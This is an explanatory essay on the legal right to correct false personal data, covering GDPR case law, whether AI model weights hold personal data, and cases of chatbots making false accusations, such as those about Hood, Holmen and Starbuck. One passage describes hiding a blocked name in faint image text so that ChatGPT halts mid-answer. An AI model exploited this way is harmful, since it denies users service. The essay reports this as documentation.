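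The CJEU applied the same test to a public register in *Deldits*, decided in March 2025. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the claimant was an Iranian who obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that he was born female and that his gender identity was male, but the asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 it refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had undergone surgery.

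The CJEU left the Hungarian court to establish the purpose of the gender entry. If the authority recorded gender to identify people, the Court said, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which the person lives. Hungary has no procedure for legally recognising a transgender identity, but the CJEU held that Hungary could not limit the right to rectification on that ground.

The test still leaves room for argument about a register's purpose. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, describes a later Hungarian claimant who relied on *Deldits*. She argued that the register in her case recorded "sex", not "sex at birth", and so should reflect the female identity in which she lived. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, rejected her claim, as the lower court had.

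### Who has to prove what

Controllers must be able to show that they comply with the accuracy principle, but a person who demands a particular correction still has to support it. In *Deldits* the CJEU held that the authority could ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" of the error, but only as much as it could reasonably require of that person. It could never demand proof of surgery, because that demand would violate the claimant's physical integrity and private life. A medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, might be enough.

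The judgment also holds that a state can restrict Article 16 only through legislation, according to the excerpt in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a page in the case-law database of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The Hungarian authority had demanded proof of surgery out of administrative habit. The same objection would seem to apply to a company that invents its own list of acceptable documents, as Equifax did. However, *Deldits* concerned a public body, and its ruling on evidence covers only gender entries in public registers.

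Häuselmann and Custers wrote a few months before the judgment and derived a stricter rule from earlier cases. The European Court of Human Rights had required "objectively verifiable evidence" from a Moldovan who wanted to change the ethnicity in his official records. In a case about the date someone left a school, Dutch courts required the error to be easy to verify objectively, and a German court compared a disputed date of birth with "objective reality". They argue from these cases that a person must show that the old data are wrong and also prove objectively that the new data are accurate.

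Quill can easily meet either standard by sending an extract from the dental register, which her namesake in Leeds could not do. Correction is harder when nobody can prove whether a statement is true. An American credit bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, but Article 16 contains no such rule, so a controller can refuse to change a statement that is merely unproven.

### When the data are a guess

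A lender's prediction about Quill and a program's guess about her mood are also personal data. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 16 applies to such inferences. In a credit-scoring case, an adviser to the CJEU suggested that people could correct the information that went into a score, but did not mention correcting the score itself. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study data protection at Oxford, interpret the Court's case law to mean that people cannot have opinions and assessments corrected.

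Häuselmann and Custers think both positions are wrong. Article 16 refers to inaccurate personal data without distinguishing inputs from outputs, and the CJEU has held that opinions about a person are personal data. They accept some exceptions, such as Nowak's exam answers and the legal analysis in an immigration file, and agree that the right should not let anyone force another person to change a value judgement. But a program's output is hardly a sincere opinion, and correcting it would not clearly violate anyone's freedom of expression. They also identify three obstacles that remain even if Article 16 applies in full.

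They call the first the *verifiability problem*. Suppose a lender's software labels Quill a high credit risk. Nobody can check the label today, because it concerns repayments she has yet to make. If the lender then refuses her the loan, nobody will ever be able to check it. The lender can reject her request to correct the label because she cannot show that it is wrong.

Two privacy scholars, Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, conclude that a prediction of this kind is neither true nor false and should be judged by whether it is fair to use. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law depends on purpose, rather than being a choice between true and false, and that the real problem is the lack of an agreed standard. A standard would help a regulator decide whether a scoring system is good enough to use on loan applicants, but it would not give Quill a replacement for "high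 risk". A system can be right about most borrowers and wrong about her, and there is no true statement to substitute until the loan has ended.

The *objectivity problem* concerns information that only the person herself can confirm. For example, a call-centre program analyses a customer's voice and records that she was angry, when she was nervous. Such mistakes are common. Häuselmann and Custers cite a test in which eight commercial systems that infer emotions from faces were 48 to 62 percent accurate. The customer knows what she felt, but her word is not objective evidence. *Deldits* eases the problem a little, because the CJEU accepted that a doctor's certificate could establish gender identity, which is also inward, but a doctor cannot certify what a caller felt during a past phone call.

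Their third obstacle, the *awareness problem*, is that people seldom know what a company has inferred about them. If a retailer's software predicts that a customer is pregnant, the retailer's privacy notice may mention only the general kind of inference it draws, and may not have to mention even that. She can ask for a copy of her data, which the CJEU has confirmed includes data the company generated itself. However, in an earlier study of access requests, Custers and Heijne found that companies often treated inferred data as trade secrets and withheld it.

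Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to justify high-risk inferences by showing, among other things, that their data and methods were accurate and statistically reliable. Häuselmann and Custers doubt that this would solve the verifiability problem, since companies could easily claim to meet the standard. For now, the practical way to challenge an inference is often to correct the facts it was based on and have the company redo it.

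### The missing figures

Europe appears to have no study of rectification like the FTC's study of what happened when ordinary people in the United States disputed their credit reports. No authority seems to publish a Europe-wide count of how many people ask for corrections or how many get them. The best recent evidence is about a different right, the right to erasure.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, coordinated an inquiry by 32 authorities in 2025. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 answered a questionnaire, 431 of them from the public sector. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it high.

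That rating is probably too favorable for controllers in general. Just under one in ten of those contacted replied, mainly because response rates were between 0.6 and 14 percent in four of the countries that contacted the most controllers. The EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the likely reasons for the low response. Some authorities let respondents remain anonymous, and some did not ask for documents to back up the answers.

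Most of the controllers that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. About 70 percent received fewer than ten a year, although the authorities had often picked organisations that handle sensitive data or large amounts of data. Controllers tended either to refuse requests rarely or to refuse more than half of them. The authorities that carried out enforcement generally found the refusals justified, and the EDPB suspects organisations that often refuse can rely on one of the legal exceptions.

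The authorities identified seven recurring faults. Seventeen authorities raised the concern that controllers lacked written procedures for handling requests. Controllers also trained staff poorly, told people too little about their rights, misapplied the exceptions, and struggled to decide how long to keep data. They left data in back-ups and used ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting data.

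The first three problems would hamper any kind of request, and the EDPB's inquiry the year before had found the same lack of procedures and information in how controllers handled access requests. Back-ups matter to corrections too, because an organisation that restores an old copy may restore the error with it, much as deleted debts returned to Equifax's files. The exceptions and retention periods mostly apply only to erasure. The erasure inquiry could not test the hardest part of a correction, which is deciding whether a record is true, because organisations seldom have to decide that when they erase one.

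Records of complaints don't fill the gap either. The EDPB's register contains more than 500 final decisions on erasure in cross-border cases, more than on any other subject, but these cover only disputes that reached a regulator. In late 2024, Häuselmann and Custers found only three CJEU rulings that dealt explicitly with rectification. The low number could mean that most controllers correct mistakes when asked, or that people give up. The EDPB's first four coordinated inquiries covered cloud services, data protection officers, access and erasure, but not rectification.

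### Whether weights contain personal data

The right to rectification covers only personal data, which clearly includes Quill's listing in the directory. It covers a model's weights only if numbers that can lead to a false sentence about her are themselves information about her.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. Software first splits text into *tokens*, often only fragments of words, so a surname such as Quill may become two pieces that also occur in many other words. Training then adjusts the weights to capture how tokens relate to one another across the whole corpus. The commissioner reasoned that no token or weight refers to a particular person the way a customer number does. A model may still produce a true statement about someone, but according to the commissioner this does not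 prove that the model had stored it. People have extracted training text by deliberately attacking models, but the commissioner considered that such attacks generally take more effort than anyone is legally required to take into account.

On the commissioner's view, storing a model therefore does not count as processing personal data, and nobody can demand access to the weights or a correction of them. But the questions users type and the answers they receive can contain personal data, so Quill could still ask the company that runs the assistant to correct its answers about her. If ten companies offer products built on the same model, she would have to ask all ten.

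The EDPB rejected the general conclusion in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. It accepted that training turns text into mathematical relationships, but said personal data may still remain "absorbed" in the weights. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data directly from the model, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain them through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators must assess each model separately and consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

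The main question is whether the law should look at how a model stores information or at what people can get out of it. The EDPB takes the second approach, which seems better. Nobody can read a name in a model's weights, but nobody can read one in an encrypted file either, and that file still contains personal data for anyone who has the key. Decrypting a file returns exactly what went in, though, while a model may produce a plausible guess. Staufer and Morehouse could not easily tell learned facts from guesses in GPT-4o's output, so Hamburg's doubt about what an output proves is reasonable for many individual statements. That doubt is harder to maintain for well-known people, whose biographies a model can reproduce at length.

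The EDPB's test is whether someone can recover personal data that went into the model, which is also awkward for people who complain about hallucinations. If the assistant invented the revocation of Quill's licence, no data about a revocation went in. Her demand to correct the answer is then stronger than her demand to correct the weights, because the sentence on the patient's screen is information about her wherever it came from.

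### How the French regulator would handle a request

The CNIL follows the EDPB and considers that large language models trained on public sources can generally provide information about people, especially public figures, and so are not anonymous. The GDPR's rights then apply to the model. The CNIL's January 2026 guidance explains how a developer should respond to requests to exercise them, and gives the developer some latitude at each stage.

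The developer must first work out whether the model contains information about the person. The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about her today. If the developer can show that it cannot identify her in the model, it may tell her so, but it must let her provide further information that would help identify her. Quill could send the questions that produce the false answer. The CNIL recommends that developers keep a list of carefully chosen prompts for checking such claims. If the developer can't rule out that the model has memorised something about her, it should say so.

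It must also find out whether the statement came from the model. An assistant that searches the web may have copied the error from the directory, and changing the weights would not fix that. The CNIL notes that the person may then need to contact somebody else. Whichever company added the document collection to the assistant must deal with the request, whether that is the assistant's supplier or another company. Quill sees only the answer, so she will often write to the wrong company.

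The developer may then weigh the harm to her against the cost of a remedy. In one of the CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model used to inform people about public figures, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In the other, a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. Quill's case is closer to the second. The CNIL mentions false attributions of wrongdoing as a harm that may justify an objection.

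She would still be unlikely to get the model corrected soon. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, since the developer can correct the training data first. It allows developers to retrain periodically so they can handle many requests at once. But they can only retrain this way if they still have the training data, which the CNIL does not always require them to keep. Developers who can't retrain within the legal time limit may filter the system's answers until the next training run. If retraining remains disproportionate, they may rely on filters indefinitely. They must show that users can't get around the filter.

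The CNIL accepts such filters as a response to requests for rectification as well as erasure. But a filter can only withhold a false statement, and a patient who asks whether Quill is licensed needs a correct answer. The CNIL also prefers a general rule that removes personal details from answers to a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because odd gaps in a model's answers can reveal who is on the list. In an assistant that people use to look up dentists, such a rule would remove Quill's details along with everyone else's. Unless the company goes beyond the guidance and supplies the correct answer, the false statement about her will be suppressed but not corrected.

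When she complains, Hamburg's view and the CNIL's may give her much the same result, a change to what the assistant displays. They differ in what the developer owes her later. Under Hamburg's view, she never gains a right to have the weights changed, however good the methods for doing so become. The CNIL warns developers that if techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse. It also expects a developer that retrains its model to supply the new version to customers, if necessary by contractually requiring them to use it, and to encourage recipients of older versions to delete them. Under Hamburg's view, an outdated model that still produces the falsehood is not in itself a data protection problem.

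### California's answer

A California statute has settled the question that divides European regulators. Since 2023 the state's consumer privacy law has let residents ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, clarified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information. Hamburg's argument, which rests on the form of the weights, would therefore fail in California.

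California's rules on evidence also favour the person more than Article 16 does. A business must consider all the circumstances, but if it was not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the person's own assertion may be enough. The business may delete disputed information instead of correcting it only if deletion would not harm the person or she agrees to it. If Quill lived in California, she could object to deletion because a model with no information about her licence might produce another guess.

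Other parts of the law limit what she could obtain. The business need only make commercially reasonable efforts, so an AI company could argue, as in France, that retraining costs too much. The law also excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes to be lawfully available from widely distributed media. That may cover much of the web text that developers train their models on. The exclusion should not cover a claim that a model made up, because the claim was never public, though the law was not written with hallucinations in mind. If the business refuses, the resident can complain to the state's regulators but generally can't sue under this law.

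### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Data that could identify a person would no longer necessarily count as personal for every organisation that holds them. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, calls this an "entity-relative" test. An AI developer could then argue that its training data, or its weights, are not personal data in its hands because it has no realistic way to find out whom they concern. That would lead to something like Hamburg's conclusion about weights, and it might also exempt training data, which Hamburg never did.

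The EU has not adopted the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had also opposed the Commission's version. The European Parliament must settle its position before the final negotiations can begin, but a split in its largest group has paused its talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. The package's changes to the EU's AI Act were in a separate bill, which is already in force.

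The member states' text does contain another change that AI companies want. noyb's *AI*, an article by a privacy group that has filed complaints against OpenAI, argues that the text would generally presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and run AI. A draft from May had dropped the Commission's version of this provision. The October version adds references to the right to object and the duty to have safeguards, but noyb points out that both already apply. People could still demand correction under Article 16, which covers even data that a company holds lawfully. Erasure would become harder, because one of the main grounds for it is that the company had no right to use the data.

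## What happened when people asked AI companies to correct false statements

European law may entitle Marta Quill to a correction, but only the company that runs the assistant can make it. People began sending AI companies such requests within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of the false statements stopped appearing, but others kept coming back. No company in the well-known cases has shown that it replaced the false statement with the true one in the model itself.

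### Brian Hood and the Italian order

In the early 2000s Brian Hood helped expose bribery at the Australian banknote printer where he worked. He later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. In early 2023 he learned that ChatGPT falsely described him as having been convicted and imprisoned over the scandal. ChatGPT correctly connected him to the scandal but got his role wrong. Bing Copilot made a similar error about the court reporter Martin Bernklau the following year.

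In March 2023 Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT's statement about him or face what would have been the first defamation suit over the chatbot. He never sued. OpenAI seems to have dealt with the problem by filtering his name, since users found in late 2024 that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The filter removed the accusation, but people could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he had been the whistleblower.

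The same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban. One required OpenAI to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored the service at the end of the month. It offered erasure and told the authority that it could not yet correct inaccuracies.

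The authority accepted this. Its order had treated erasure as a fallback for when correction was impossible, but it left OpenAI to report whether correction was possible, and OpenAI's answer made erasure the normal remedy. OpenAI added a removal form to its website but warned there that a request "does not guarantee" that the information would disappear from ChatGPT's answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*.

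### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure. Birthdays are the kind of arbitrary fact that language models tend to make up, and this one was easy to check without weighing evidence or judging a reputation.

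Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase his incorrect date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) quotes the company's explanation that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". At the time, OpenAI had no way to block one detail about a public figure without blocking the rest, so hiding the wrong birthday would also have hidden a lot of accurate information.

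Łukasz Olejnik, a Polish security researcher, complained to his country's regulator in 2023 after asking OpenAI what data it held about him and pointing out errors in ChatGPT's answers. At one point OpenAI tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating anything about him, which he called "an obvious misunderstanding" of what he wanted.

In 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board told OpenAI that technical impossibility was no excuse for breaking the law and that it must make it easier for people to get their data corrected, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. But no regulator has enforced this in Schrems's case. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it could not handle the complaint alone, and the complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI's European subsidiary.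 The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the complaint reached a handling unit there in January 2025. It was still pending late that year, with no later step recorded.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public position and has never faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to kill his third son. Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The age gap in the answer was also close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025).

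He wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further) until it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had stopped generating the story. OpenAI had added web search, and ChatGPT now looked people up when users asked about them. It could summarise passages about the Norwegian man, who was not well known, instead of relying on its weights alone. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an older version and that search had improved accuracy (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

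In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that this was not a correction, because the false information may remain in the model and the GDPR covers data a company keeps to itself as well as data it displays. It adds that OpenAI trains on conversations by default, so the story could end up in a later model. Holmen can't rule this out because OpenAI, according to noyb, does not answer requests for access to such data. The search feature also protects him only when ChatGPT uses it. Otherwise, ChatGPT again relies on whatever its weights contain.

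The argument depends on the weights containing the murder story in some stable form, and the evidence for that is weak. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb told the BBC that ChatGPT produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It conceded that the earlier questions might have influenced the answer about his children. Different stories on each attempt suggest that the model had almost no information about the family and generated new details each time. However, noyb says that the answer also appeared in other users' accounts, and that Holmen had turned off the feature that carries information over from past chats.

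The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the site's journalists asked ChatGPT and four rival chatbots about Holmen and could not get any of them to repeat the accusation. They also noted that noyb had published only a screenshot, not the full conversation, and had not shared evidence of the answers in other accounts. noyb had searched newspaper archives for a murder case connected with Holmen's name and found none, so a mix-up with a namesake looks unlikely. The journalists' test is limited evidence, because four of the chatbots ran on other companies' models and ChatGPT had changed since August 2024. Probably nobody outside OpenAI can now find out whether the story was a belief or a single invention.

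If the model made up the statement, the right outcome for a private man is a response that it has no information about him. Fine-tuning the model to give accurate results about him might mean training it on information about his family, which he may not want.

noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued at length that the Irish office made no real decisions about ChatGPT. It accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator. The Norwegian authority sent the case to Ireland anyway, as noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed it as pending, and the last entry in its log dated from June 2025.

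The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint that was resolved. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI explained that its training data were not linked to identities or indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs.

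The complainant had already told OpenAI that its system did not make personal data easily accessible. The Commission nevertheless considered the dispute resolved and asked the complainant to reply if they disagreed. It received no reply and closed the file in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. Because the dispute was about access, nobody had to establish whether a statement was true.

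### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". People tried other names and found several with the same effect. Besides Brian Hood, these included Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation, and Guido Scorza, a board member of the Italian data protection authority.

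OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon restored the name. It did not explain how the other names got on the list. ChatGPT was known to have made false and damaging claims about at least two of the men, so OpenAI probably blocked some names in response to complaints. The filter seems to have been a separate check on the finished text, since developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could get the names. The block did not change anything the weights contained about these men.

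A check of this kind compares strings of letters, so it cannot distinguish between people with the same name. For a few days, nobody called David Mayer could use ChatGPT to edit a CV or summarise an email that contained their name. A teacher with a student called Brian Hood would have had the same problem for longer. The filter also gave outsiders a way to interfere with ChatGPT. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could hide "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, which would make ChatGPT stop mid-answer when a user asked about the picture.

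A missing answer can also look suspicious in itself. After "David Mayer" became news, people speculated online about what the man had to hide.

### What the request forms promise

The most detailed account of how an AI company currently handles correction requests comes from a joint investigation of OpenAI by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI first checks that the information relates to the person asking, and then that the model produced something inaccurate. If both are true, it decides case by case whether to attempt a fix. If it can't correct the error for technical reasons, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist so that they no longer appear in ChatGPT's answers.

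The commissioners called this pragmatic but found a problem with the first step. OpenAI acts only on information it can tie to the requester, which it often can't do when the requester has a common name. ChatGPT confuses Quill with another dentist because they share a name, and OpenAI might turn down her request for the same reason. Holmen's unusual name would make verification easier.

The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. During the investigation, OpenAI changed how it handles corrections. When someone submits a request, it can now prompt ChatGPT to search the web whenever a user asks about that person and to base its answer on current pages. It has also developed a way to block a single detail about a public figure. OpenAI could presumably use these tools to hide Schrems's wrong birthday without hiding anything else, or to have ChatGPT look up the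 date.

The search method comes closest to real correction of any method these companies have described, because the user may get the true statement instead of no answer, depending on what the search finds. For Quill, that might be the dental register or the directory that merged her with her namesake.

OpenAI also told the commissioners that it now masks many names, phone numbers and other personal details in the web pages it uses for training, so later models should learn less about private people. This reduces the risk that a model will repeat false gossip from a forum, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing a biography for a name that wasn't in its training data.

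The federal commissioner considered the complaint well-founded and conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta accepted that the measures were an improvement but held that OpenAI still lacked the consent their laws require for data scraped from the web. None of the authorities tested the newer models. They relied on OpenAI's own description to assess whether the new measures were adequate, so there is no independent evidence of how often a correction request now leads to a correct answer. OpenAI must send them quarterly reports on its remaining commitments, which cover matters such as transparency and data retention but not corrections.

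Other companies make similar promises in less detail. In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic said it would make a reasonable effort to correct false personal information in its Claude models' answers, but warned that the models' complexity might make this unfeasible. In its privacy notice for Gemini, Google told people in Europe that they could ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. On its form, Meta asked people for the question that had produced the information and a screenshot. None of these companies appears to publish how many of its chatbot's false statements it has corrected.

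Asking for a screenshot is reasonable, since the company needs to see the error before it can fix it. But only someone who has seen the false answer can supply one, and in Quill's case that was a patient rather than Quill.

### Suing for defamation

In the United States, which has no general right to rectification, people have turned to defamation law. It is meant to compensate people for harm to their reputation, but it also gives companies a reason to act on complaints. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If someone tells a company about a false statement before suing, it is harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

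In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds, although he had nothing to do with the case. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia without first asking for a correction.

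Walters lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had shown warnings about its accuracy and Riehl himself had not believed it. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. He argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot made things up and promoted it as a research tool anyway, but the court did not consider that enough. The ruling is little guide on correction, because one journalist saw the statement, checked it and did not publish it, so OpenAI had nothing to stop.

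Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, complained to Meta before suing it. In August 2024 he discovered that Meta's chatbot placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and he told the company that this was false. By his account, Meta responded by keeping his name out of the chatbot's written answers, but its voice feature was still repeating the accusation the following spring. He sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, publicly apologised and admitted that the company's fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

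Meta settled that August and hired Starbuck to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The companies' lawyers never had to explain to a court what the fix was. Few people who complain about a chatbot have an online following large enough to get an apology from an executive, so the outcome is a poor guide to what others can expect.

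Starbuck's suit against Google contains the longest record of notices. Judge Adams (2026) describes it in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware Superior Court ruling. At that stage of the case, she had to assume that his allegations were true. In December 2023, Starbuck found that Bard, then Google's chatbot, linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagged Google's chief executive and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Ten weeks later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation.

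On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department. He then listed 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October. They included accusations of rape and claims that he had a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of the statements is true.

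The claim that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot appears four times in two weeks, and allegations of sexual assault appear throughout the list. Other accusations, such as the shooting, appear once. The list doesn't show which questions produced the answers, so we can't tell from it how consistently Google's models made any one claim. But it suggests why a letter about specific sentences may achieve little. If Google had filtered out every statement Starbuck had reported by 12 August, its models could still have generated the false claim about the shooting in October.

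Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She knew of no binding precedent that required him to explain this at this stage. She had not seen the letters, but thought they might have identified the same false statements and reached people who could have acted on them. If Starbuck can prove that, it would support a finding of actual malice.

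The ruling only allows the case to continue, and some of the allegations it let through look weak. Starbuck says he received responses from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. A chatbot that fabricates criminal records could have made up that number too. Adams declined to reject these claims before the parties had exchanged evidence. That exchange could be useful beyond this case, because Google may have to disclose what it did after each notice and what it was able to do.

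Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that people were cancelling contracts. Some former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and attached a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

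Google has said that it acted quickly to fix the error once it knew. But in November 2025, eight months after the suit began, a New York Times reporter searched for the company's name with the word "complaint" and still got an answer about a lawsuit by the attorney general. Google may have corrected the answer to one query and missed another that a worried customer is likely to type. That would fail the requirement that a correction hold however the query is worded.

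The case has hardly reached these questions. Google moved it to federal court, where large companies often expect to do better. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had moved the case too late, because the letter had shown from the start how much money was at stake (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) confirms that the case went back to state court.

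*Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that a German court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI summaries and ordered it to remove them immediately or pay a fine. When people searched for two publishing businesses with the word "scam", the summaries described the firms as known for dubious practices. The court found that the summaries had confused them with other companies. Such an order is more useful than damages to someone who mainly wants a falsehood to stop, but it requires only removal. A reader who searches again may find no answer where there should be a favourable one.

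### The companies' defences

Disclaimers have been AI companies' most successful defence in court. OpenAI relied on one against Walters, and Google has raised the same defence against Starbuck, though Adams would not consider it until she knew which warnings users had seen. The defence is reasonable for a single answer to a careful reader such as Riehl, a journalist who had the real lawsuit to hand and checked. But Wolf River says its customers read a summary at the top of a search page and took their business elsewhere. Readers cannot tell from a general warning which answers are wrong, and the warning is a poor reason to keep showing a statement once the company knows it is false. noyb adds that the GDPR has no exemption for companies that say they may be inaccurate.

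OpenAI is right that the weights contain no record to correct, and the Canadian commissioners recognised that the design of its models creates technical challenges. This explains why the company could not simply change Schrems's birthday in the model. But ChatGPT could still give the right date, because a company can keep a list of verified corrections and give the model the relevant entry whenever someone asks about a person on the list, much as OpenAI now does with search results. The obstacle would then be the cost of checking entries and telling apart people with the same name, which credit bureaus also face.

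Freedom of expression is the most serious objection to granting every request. Public figures have a motive to call accurate reports false, and OpenAI says it weighs privacy against the public's access to information. American law makes public figures prove actual malice so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep people from reporting on them. But the objection is stronger against blocking a name than against correcting an answer. When OpenAI blocked Hood's name, the public lost access to a true story about a man who exposed bribery, whereas correcting the answer would not have reduced anyone's access to information.

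The law gives companies little incentive to correct a false statement, which is the better remedy. Once a company has notice of the statement, it risks liability if the statement appears again. The easiest way to avoid that is to stop mentioning the person, since a corrected answer takes more work and might contain a new mistake. A company that receives a complaint therefore has good reason to do this unless a regulator insists on the true statement, as the Italian authority might have done in 2023.

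## Rewriting a fact in the weights: model editing

OpenAI told Max Schrems that it could not correct his date of birth in ChatGPT, but researchers have been changing single facts inside language models for several years. In *model editing*, they calculate a small change to the weights that makes the model state a new fact, and they try to leave the rest of what it has learned unchanged. If this worked well, an engineer could correct a fact about Marta Quill roughly as a clerk corrects a credit file.

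Model editing has so far worked well for the exact question the engineer had in mind and poorly for most others. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested three well-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The new facts resembled news, such as a company's new chief executive, and the new office-holders were invented so that the model could not have learned about them already. The edited models gave the new answer 90 to 97 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 38 to 63 percent of the time when the question was reworded. They were right only 3 to 4 percent of the time on questions that depended on the new fact without asking for it, such as what the slogan is of the company the new chief executive runs.

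Many current assistants reason step by step before they answer. When Gao and colleagues had the edited models do this, even direct recall dropped to between 5 and 18 percent. Much of this pattern comes from how these methods change a model.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it changes layer by layer. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the numbers representing the name, and the model often lost the answer. In a third, they kept the noise but restored the original numbers at a single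 point in the network.

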